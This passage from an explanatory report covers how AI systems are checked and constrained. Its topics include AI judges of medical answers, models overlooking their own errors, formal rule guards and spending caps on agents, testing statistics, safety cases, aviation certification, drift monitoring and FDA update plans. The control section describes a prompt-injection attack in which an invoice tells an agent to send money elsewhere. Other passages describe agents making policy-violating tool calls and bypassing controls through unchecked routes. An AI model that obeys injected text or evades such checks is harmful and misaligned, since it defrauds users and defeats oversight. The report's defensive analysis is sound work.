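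For retrieval, Basu and colleagues added eight similar messages that physicians had already labelled. On the scripted cases, this raised the share of hazards caught by Claude and GPT-5.5 to 100%. On the real messages, it lowered the share from 30% to 22% for Claude and from 32% to 26% for GPT-5.5. This may be because the search found good matches for textbook descriptions but poor ones for the way patients write.

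### A second model as judge

Kaumenova and colleagues also tested an output check in which DeepSeek-R1, whose developer made none of the assistants, compared each answer with the instructions. If it marked an answer wrong, software replaced that answer with advice to contact the hospital.

| Assistant | Answers rated | Harmful before the check | Harmful after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 251 | 33 | 11 |
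| Llama 3.3 70B | 237 | 30 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 9 | 8 |
| o3 | 231 | 10 | 9 |

The judge removed two-thirds of the weakest assistant's harmful answers but about a tenth of those from the two strongest assistants. The numbers for the strong models are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if their remaining errors are hard for any model to spot. A judge that catches a weak model's mistakes may therefore miss most of those made by the stronger model a hospital would choose.

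Measured against the experts' ratings, the judge flagged 58% of the wrong answers, and 56% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Some of its apparent false alarms came from applying the instructions more strictly than the experts had. The rest would have made patients phone with questions the assistant had answered correctly, and the table does not account for these unnecessary calls.

### Does a model share the blind spots of its own kind?

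Critics of AI judges argue that a model checking AI output will overlook errors it would make itself. The evidence for this is strong when a model checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

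The models might simply accept almost anything, so the researchers gave each one wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were, a model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when it had written the answer itself. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1.5 to 1), it would accept about 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

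Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again helped little, because the model repeated the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. The researchers got better results with a narrower check. The model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival one. A fresh session then looks only for that detail, and the answer is accepted only if the detail supports it. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that only solved the problem again.

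Different models do help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured a checker's value as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

If a model is right 70% of the time and 85% of the answers a checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself. More capable models were better at checking models from other families, but not at checking themselves. Gains were also larger for mathematics and logic than for most other tasks, so a hospital whose questions are mostly about facts may benefit less.

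Using a second model to check the first one's work may help partly because the second model is a better checker, rather than simply a different one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, and a cheap outside model was no better than the original. Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, so the comparison is tentative.

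There are also reasons to expect the advantage to shrink. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that ordinary language models' errors were correlated even with those of models built specifically to make judgements. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading a less accurate one tends to give too high a mark, because the grader counts a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect is often larger when both models come from the same company.

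A strong model is therefore useful for judging a different model's work, while a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence. Even with a separate judge, multiplying the two models' miss rates may not give the combined miss rate, because both models may miss the same hazards. In Basu and colleagues' study, flagging every message that either Claude or Gemini flagged caught no more hazards than using Claude alone, and it added a few false alarms.

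### Turning a written policy into rules

Conventional software can catch some errors without a judge. Suppose the hospital lets patients move an appointment once, with at least 24 hours' notice. Engineers can turn this policy into a formal rule that allows a change only if the patient making the request owns the booking, the appointment has not been moved before, and it is at least 24 hours away. When the assistant proposes a change, software checks these three facts in the booking system and allows or blocks the change, regardless of the assistant's reasons.

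*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that such checks can even help an agent finish its task. If a booking system accepts a forbidden change, the agent continues without noticing the error, and the task ends in the wrong state. Blocking the change gives the agent a chance to correct itself. The benefit appears only when software can determine from the system's records whether an action breaks the rule, the tool would otherwise have allowed the violation, and agents actually attempt it. The rule "Patients may move an appointment if they have a good reason" does not meet the first condition, because the records cannot settle whether a reason is good.

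A formal rule can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system of this kind, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If an engineer types 42 hours instead of 24, the software will enforce the mistake every time. The paper recommends having people who didn't write the rules write the test cases, and deliberately introducing errors into the rules to see whether the tests detect them.

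### Limits on what an agent can do

Agents sound more dangerous than chatbots, and in some ways they are. But an action is easier to limit than a sentence, because a payment has an amount, a recipient and a time. Suppose a bank's assistant pays a customer's household bills under these controls:

- It can use only this customer's current account and can pay only companies the customer has paid before (least privilege, which means giving the agent no more access than its task requires).
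- It can pay up to £500 at a time and £1,000 a day (spending caps).
- The customer has to approve anything larger, or any new recipient (staged approval).
- The bank holds each payment to a new recipient for a day, so that the customer can cancel it (a reversible step).

If the controls work, the most a malfunctioning assistant can do in a day without anyone's approval is pay £1,000 to companies the customer already uses. Most of that is probably recoverable. The bank can state this limit without knowing anything about the language model. It also needs a monthly cap, because £1,000 a day adds up to £30,000 a month if the customer never looks at the account.

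The customer's approval, like that of a bank's own reviewers, is most useful for a few large or unusual payments. Singapore's government takes a similar approach in guidance from January 2026. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry, MDDI, tells organisations to limit agents' autonomy, tools and data, and to define significant checkpoints where a person must approve. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework specifically calls for approval of irreversible actions, such as payments.

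### Who may change the limits

The controls have to sit outside the model, because the text it reads can manipulate it. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document such as an invoice, for example "send the money to this account instead", and an agent that reads the invoice may follow it. Adding a warning about such tricks to the agent's own prompt is not a dependable defense, because the warning is also text, which the agent may fail to follow. A payment system that rejects unknown accounts will block the transfer even if the agent is tricked into requesting it.

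*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, 2026) describes a design in which the owner of the data sets the maximum access that any agent can have. The people who configure a particular agent can narrow that access but never widen it. Millstone, who works for a software company, proved this property under stated conditions and tested the design on imitations of two business systems. The tests did not cover controls on changing data, human approval or limits on totals, which matter most for payments.

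*Trident* (2026) applies the same idea to spending. An administrator writes a root policy before anyone uses the agent. In the paper's example, a company's agent may pay at most $5,000, and only to a vendor on file. For each task, a language model writes a narrower policy from the user's request. If an employee asks for a $200 lunch order, the task policy might allow a $200 payment to one café. The agent would need the employee's approval to spend $350, and nobody could approve $6,000 during the task.

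Using a language model to write the task policy risks letting a model loosen the rules meant to constrain language models. The root policy limits that risk, because even a badly written task policy can't allow more than the root policy does. The administrator still has to set the root limit no higher than the company could bear to lose.

### What the protection costs in finished tasks

*LEANGUARD* (2026) measured the drawbacks of enforcing rules outside the model. The system stores a written policy as formal rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. The researchers tested it with several models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks.

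| Arrangement | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| No guard | 72.7% |
| Guard that explains why it blocked a call | 70.9% |
| Guard that only blocks the call | 68.9% |

Without the guard, agents made at least 33 calls that violated the policy, went through and changed something. With the guard, no forbidden calls ran. The guard that gave feedback lowered performance by 1.8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The guard that only blocked calls lowered it by 3.8 points, which is probably a real loss. An explanation lets the agent look for a permitted way to finish the task.

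Results varied widely around the average. With feedback, one small model's task completion rate rose 4.4 points, while a larger model's fell 6.5 points. A company should therefore measure the effect with its own model and tasks. The 6.5-point loss is close to the 7.4% of harmless medical questions that Llama Guard blocked, so enforcing rules does not necessarily interfere less with legitimate work than filtering text does, but it gives the company a definite limit.

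LEANGUARD limits an agent only where its rules apply. It would allow an agent to refund the wrong item if the refund met every condition, and it does not check for bad advice. It also depends on knowing what each tool does. A tool that changes one booking is easy to analyse, but LEANGUARD could not determine the effects of a tool that runs any command on a computer. Companies can avoid much of this difficulty by giving agents many narrow tools instead of one powerful one.

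An agent can bypass all these controls if it can act through a route that the software doesn't check, so companies have to test for such routes as well as test the rules.

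## Evidence that the safeguards work, before and after release

A bank that limits the payments its AI assistant can make still has to check whether those limits work. Testing can show this when the reliability target is modest, but nobody can run enough tests to confirm the strictest targets. For those, engineers also rely on simpler components, tests that introduce faults on purpose, and a written argument that the system is safe. Some of this evidence no longer applies once the AI or the environment it runs in changes.

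### What a clean test record proves

If a component fails in a fraction *p* of trials, its chance of passing *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

| Target | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
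|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 3,000 |
| 1 failure in 100,000 demands | 300,000 |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so meeting the second target would then take about 470,000 trials. If the team retrains the AI in response, the count goes back to zero because the clean trials were run on a different model.

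The trials must also resemble real use and be independent of each other. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 300,000 in less than three hours, but successive pictures are nearly identical, so the whole set may provide no more evidence than a few hundred separate scenes. Testers must also be able to recognise failures. If they notice only half of them, 300,000 trials with no observed failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 50,000, not 1 in 100,000.

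Bloomfield and Rushby expect random testing, robustness checks and "red-teaming" (trying to provoke bad behaviour) to provide very little confidence. They say developers cannot raise everyday reliability to the level a critical system needs by trying harder with the same methods. The case for reliability has to rest instead on parts that engineers can understand.

The hospital's dosing adviser depends on the cap for much of its safety. Engineers can read all of the cap's code and test it on 300,000 invented orders in minutes.

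### Breaking things on purpose

Protection systems are idle most of the time, so ordinary operation reveals little about them. Engineers therefore use fault injection, in which they deliberately cause a fault and record how the system responds. The Collins team did this by having a badly trained network steer a taxiing aircraft.

For the self-driving car with a simple braking controller, a set of tests might include these:

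| Injected fault | Correct response | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI accelerates towards a stationary obstacle | The simple controller stops the car | Distance left when the car stops |
| The distance sensor freezes at 80 metres | The monitor detects the contradiction with the car's speed and brakes | Time until braking starts |
| The monitor's computer stops | The brakes apply when its signal disappears | Time since the last signal |
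| A plastic bag blows across the road | The car doesn't make an emergency stop | False triggers per 1,000 hours |
| The AI heads for the obstacle again after a recovery | The simple controller keeps control | Number of switches back and forth |

The braking delay needs its own test because the safety calculation depends on it. The car switches controllers 54 metres from an obstacle, assuming that braking starts within 0.5 seconds. If tests show that it can take 0.7 seconds when the computer is busy, the car needs about 60 metres to stop. A car that switched at 54 metres would then hit the obstacle at nearly 8 metres per second, even though the monitor had detected the danger correctly and triggered the right response.

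The company needs to test separately for false triggers on ordinary roads. To show that they occur less than once in 10,000 hours, it needs 30,000 hours without one. It can get many of those hours by replaying recordings of earlier drives through the monitor. It needs to test recovery on a real vehicle or a very good simulator, because recovery depends on the brakes and tyres as much as on the software.

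If the car handles 300 injected faults correctly, the company can be 95% confident that it mishandles fewer than 1 in 100 faults of the same kind. This figure doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody thought to inject. The brakes at Lac-Mégantic would have passed a test that cut the hose, but not one with a slow leak. Engineers should therefore vary the size and speed of each fault and also test faults in pairs. They should run these tests in a simulator, because ten kinds of fault at five strengths each give 1,125 pairs that combine two different kinds.

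### An argument with its doubts attached

Test results don't explain why they are enough. A safety case does this by connecting a claim about safety to the evidence for it through an argument that other people can check. A fragment of the hospital's case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 recommendation in 100,000 reaches a patient as a dangerous overdose |
| Argument | An overdose gets through only if the AI recommends it and the cap fails to block it. The AI does so at most once in 1,000 recommendations, and the cap has at most a 1 in 100 chance of containing a dangerous fault |
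| Evidence | 3,000 representative cases in which the AI recommended no overdose; a review of the cap's code; 300,000 invented orders that the cap handled correctly |
| Doubt | The AI and the cap take the patient's weight from the same record, which may be wrong |

If a wrong patient weight makes both parts fail once in 10,000 recommendations, the claim is false, even if both parts did well in their tests. The hospital could show that reweighing patients makes such errors rare enough. Otherwise, it would have to weaken the claim to 11 overdoses in 100,000 recommendations and decide openly whether that is acceptable.

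Bloomfield and Rushby require this treatment of doubt in their method, Assurance 2.0. Anyone can attach a doubt, which they call a "defeater", to any part of the case. Before the case is finished, its authors must either refute each defeater with further argument and evidence or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same worry can see the answer.

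The method also requires that the smaller claims in each step, if true, guarantee the larger one. Authors must separate what they measured ("the cap handled 300,000 invented orders correctly") from what they conclude ("the cap will stop overdoses on the ward") and justify the inference. They must also ask whether they would have found the same evidence if the claim were false.

For example, an engineer might estimate a 10% chance that the dose cap misreads doses written in micrograms. If every test order was in milligrams, the cap would pass with or without this fault, so the chance would still be 10% even after 300,000 orders. Suppose instead that the test used a few hundred orders, including some in micrograms, and that a faulty cap would pass it only 1 time in 100. A pass would then lower the chance of the fault to about 0.1%.

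Critics object that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because the people who write them set out to show that a system is safe and tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006, a fire destroyed an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people involved in the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of service.

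Bloomfield and Rushby agree with much of this and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. Their remedies include starting from the claim that the system is unsafe and trying to refute it, and writing a counter-case that argues against the assurance case's conclusion. Both should help, especially if the people who write the counter-case gain nothing from the system's approval.

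Assurance 2.0 also requires conclusions so secure that assessors cannot think of any new information that would change their minds. This is reasonable for a cap that compares two numbers. For a neural network whose failures nobody can list, assessors can nearly always think of such information, so an honest assurance case would require them to accept many doubts as remaining risks. Readers would know about these risks, but would still have to decide whether a system with so many is safe enough.

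### A runway system at the highest assurance level

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents an argument of this kind for a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose pointed along the centre line of the runway after touchdown. The paper assigns the system level A because its failure could be catastrophic. Researchers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova did the work. The FAA sponsored it and published it in July 2026, but it is not FAA policy.

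The system has three cameras, on the nose and both wings. Each sends images to its own perception unit, which contains a filter and a neural network. The filter rejects images unlike the training data. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A flight management computer compares the three sets of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot. If all three disagree for ten cycles in a row, the computer must announce a failure.

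The argument uses three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to approve software that existing standards do not suit:

| Property | What engineers have to show | Difficulty with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written requirements capture what people want from the component | The training data act as detailed requirements, so they must match the conditions of use |
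| Correctness | The component meets those requirements in all foreseeable conditions | The data for the final check must be separate from the data used in development |
| Innocuity | Nothing else in the component has an unacceptable effect | Nobody can tell which parts of a network are "something else" |

Innocuity caused the most trouble. A network can give a wrong answer for a normal image it has never seen, and the perception unit cannot detect the error. Paul and colleagues therefore count any output that could contribute to an accident as a failure of the network, even if occasional wrong answers are normal for such a model. Engineers must deal with each failure they identify, either inside the component or further along the chain. This is why the design has three perception units and a computer that compares their outputs.

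The approach is sound, but Paul and colleagues do not resolve one weakness in the comparison. If the three units run the same network, they may all make the same mistake and agree with each other, so the computer would announce nothing. This is an obvious worry for night landings, because the network in the study had an error score of 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 on morning, afternoon and overcast images. The network was also trained on images from a simulated right-wing camera at a single runway, while the design adds cameras on the nose and left wing.

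The alarm also takes time. If a cycle lasts a tenth of a second, the computer takes one second to report a failure, during which an aircraft rolling at 50 metres per second covers 50 metres. With no pilot on board, the alarm helps only if another system can take over the steering. Paul and colleagues present the three units as a simple illustration and mention other ways to catch such errors.

Paul and colleagues set out what engineers would have to show but do not supply the evidence for a real aircraft, so much of the argument remains unproved. They leave open how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the filter, how to measure a network's probability of failure, how to test whether a dataset represents the conditions of use, and how to detect a network's failures in operation. They also accept that nobody can prove the list of failures is complete. Even a perfect score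 on the researchers' 26,396 test images, treated as independent, would show only that the network fails on fewer than about 1 image in 8,800.

### The aviation standard that is still missing

The planned industry standard for machine learning in aviation would be little help to a company that wanted to build the runway system. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, formed a joint committee in 2019 and are writing the standard as ARP6983/ED-324. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the first release will cover only assurance levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A or B.

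The committee has also been slow to finish the standard. It opened a draft for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE has set a target of June 2027 for supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

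The draft standard adds a machine learning stage to the usual development process. In this stage, developers specify the component, manage its data, then train and check the model. Existing standards apply once engineers start turning the model into software and hardware for the aircraft. Developers must also show that the model performs as well on the aircraft's computer as it did on the more powerful machines used for training.

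The FAA worries that the standard concentrates on how developers make a model and not enough on what the finished model does. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants evidence about the deployed model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. This concern is justified because a careful process is weak evidence about a network whose weights nobody can trace to a requirement. But measuring the finished model is still subject to the limit of 3/*n*, so the FAA's approach would not by itself make a level A claim possible.

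The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, are starting with modest uses. The FAA has agreed with Collins on how to show compliance for a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the pilot makes the decision. At first, EASA will accept no AI components at levels A or B, and it doesn't lower a component's level just because the component is a small part of a larger system.

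EASA also needs the standard to support its own rules on AI. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and that comments closed in March. As of September 2026, EASA had not responded to them. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

### Noticing that performance has drifted

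A system that was safe at release can become unsafe without anyone changing it, which engineers call drift. Suppose a hospital switches to a laboratory whose equipment reports slightly better kidney function for the same blood sample. The dosing adviser would then recommend slightly higher doses for many patients, and no single recommendation would look wrong.

Near-misses reveal drift sooner than accidents, which are too rare in a well-protected system. If a fleet of cars has one accident per 100,000 hours and one near-miss per 1,000, it would average 20 near-misses in 20,000 hours. If the underlying rate doubled, it would average 40, which is a noticeable difference. The fleet would have to run for 2 million hours to show the same increase in accidents. "Near-miss" needs a definition that software can apply, such as any emergency stop that leaves less than a metre between the car and the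 obstacle.

A change in how often a monitor triggers is another early sign. Suppose the speed limiters on a factory's carts cut the motors about 20 times a month. If conditions haven't changed, chance alone would produce 35 or more cuts in fewer than 1 month in 500, so engineers should investigate a month with 35. The cause might be harmless, such as an extra shift, so they should count triggers per hour of operation. A month with no triggers would be even more suspicious, since it probably means somebody has disconnected a limiter or changed its threshold.

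Neither rate measures the AI's dangerous errors directly. If drift makes the AI fail in a way the monitor can't detect, the trigger rate may stay flat while the risk rises. The company therefore also has to check a random sample of ordinary outputs, including some that raised no alarm. To rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 with about 95% confidence, it would need to check 3,000 outputs each month and find no errors.

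### Re-estimating failure rates in use

Data from operation can also replace the estimates made before release. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes dividing the operational design domain (ODD) by conditions such as weather and time of day, then updating the estimate for each combination separately by counting the AI's successes and failures. A company can collect these counts in "shadow mode", in which the AI processes real inputs but its outputs control nothing.

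After *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is

(*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

This formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the ordinary success rate. The additions barely change the estimate when there are thousands of observations, but they keep it close to 50% when there are very few. In that case the method also reports high uncertainty. When the detector missed the only truck that appeared on a foggy night, the formula gave 33% instead of 0%.

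Herd and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that finds people in pictures taken from cars:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

The overall detection rate hides the poor result in fog at dawn or dusk, though it looks precise because it is based on 24,650 people. Only 22 people appeared in those foggy pictures, so the true rate in those conditions could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%. An engineer could collect more pictures in fog or keep the car off the road when it is foggy. The separate rates also help a company that wants to expand to a new city. If a tenth of the people there appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, the overall detection rate would fall to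 about 61%, even with the same model.

Sometimes the car can't tell which situation it is in. If it estimates an 80% chance of rain and the detector then misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry count. Mistakes about the weather can still make the AI look more reliable than it is. When Herd and colleagues wrongly assigned successes and failures from clear days to foggy dawns, the estimated reliability in fog rose quickly because there was little real evidence to outweigh them.

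The method has two weaknesses that matter for safety. It counts every missed person equally, although missing someone close to the car is much worse than missing someone far away. It also never discounts old evidence, so its estimate responds slowly to drift. Suppose a detector found 9,000 of its first 10,000 pedestrians in rain, and then a worn lens cut its detection rate to 70%. After another 1,000 pedestrians, the running estimate would still be 88%.

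Herd and colleagues suggest giving older observations less weight. In this example, an estimate from only the last 1,000 pedestrians would show the full drop. An estimate from only the last 20 would vary widely by chance, so engineers have to choose between noticing a change early and measuring it accurately.

### Why a changed model may void earlier evidence

The natural response to drift is to retrain the model, but this can cost the company much of the evidence it has gathered. How much depends on how far the evidence relied on the AI:

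| Evidence from before the change | After the AI is retrained |
|---|---|
| The AI's failure rate | No longer valid until testers repeat the trials |
| Tests of a monitor that reads the network's internal values | No longer valid, because the same values may now mean something else |
| The share of the AI's errors that a second model catches | Doubtful, because the new model makes different errors |
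| The share that human reviewers catch | Doubtful, because the remaining errors may be rarer or more plausible |
| Review and tests of a fixed cap | Still valid if the format and units of the AI's output are the same |
| Fault injection that allowed for any command from the AI | Still valid |

A company can save some work by running the old and new models on the same inputs. The new model can be wrong where the old one was right only if their outputs differ. If the old model's failure rate is *f* and the two differ on a share *d* of inputs, the new model's failure rate is at most *f* + *d*. With *f* at 1 in 100,000 and *d* at 1 in 1,000, this limit is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the old failure rate. People can lower the limit by examining the cases where the models differ. There would be about 300 of these in 300,000 trials, which is a manageable number.

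Testing a new model on recorded data works well if the model reads X-rays, because the image is the same whichever model reads it. It works badly if the model drives a car, because once the new model steers differently, the car is in a different place and the recording no longer shows what would happen next.

Changes outside the model can also invalidate evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that when the computer that runs the model changes, EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which assurance objectives the company must reassess, so approval of the earlier version does not carry over automatically.

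### Releasing updates and taking them back

Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated robot that received six rounds of new skills. Software first checked whether each new version worked with the existing planner, safety policies and recovery procedures. The version then ran in an isolated test and in shadow mode before it could control the robot. Monitoring continued afterwards, and the system could roll back to the previous version.

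| | Immediate replacement | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe versions activated | 60% by the last round | None |

The safeguard lowered the task completion rate by 5.5 percentage points, which seems worthwhile. About 40% of the faults that updates introduced appeared only in shadow mode, so isolated tests would have missed them. The researchers repeated the six rounds 15 times and found no unsafe versions. If the 90 rounds are treated as independent trials, that result is still compatible with a rate of about 3%.

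Rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where performance drifted after activation, so a company should test it like any other fallback. Rollback must also restore the old version's thresholds and data formats, or its monitor may check for the wrong values. Even a successful rollback only undoes the update, so it won't help if the problem is a change outside the model, such as a new laboratory.

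A medical device manufacturer normally needs fresh approval for a change that could significantly affect safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a change stays within the plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Congress explicitly authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI software two years later.

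For the dosing adviser, a plan might allow monthly retraining on new records from the same kinds of patient. It could require each new version to pass a test on 3,000 cases that the developers have never seen, with results reported separately for older patients and those with kidney disease. Extending the adviser to children would fall outside the plan because it would change the product's intended use.

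Choosing the tests before anyone knows the results protects well against confirmation bias. But the FDA approves a procedure for producing new models without seeing the models, so a weak test can do harm repeatedly. If a manufacturer tests 12 slightly worse models in a year and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one reaches patients is 46%. Developers who reuse the same test cases will also gradually fit their models to those cases.

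The plan should also compare every new version with the one the FDA originally authorised. If each version could instead be up to 1 percentage point less accurate than the one before, ten updates could lower accuracy by 10 points without breaking the rule.
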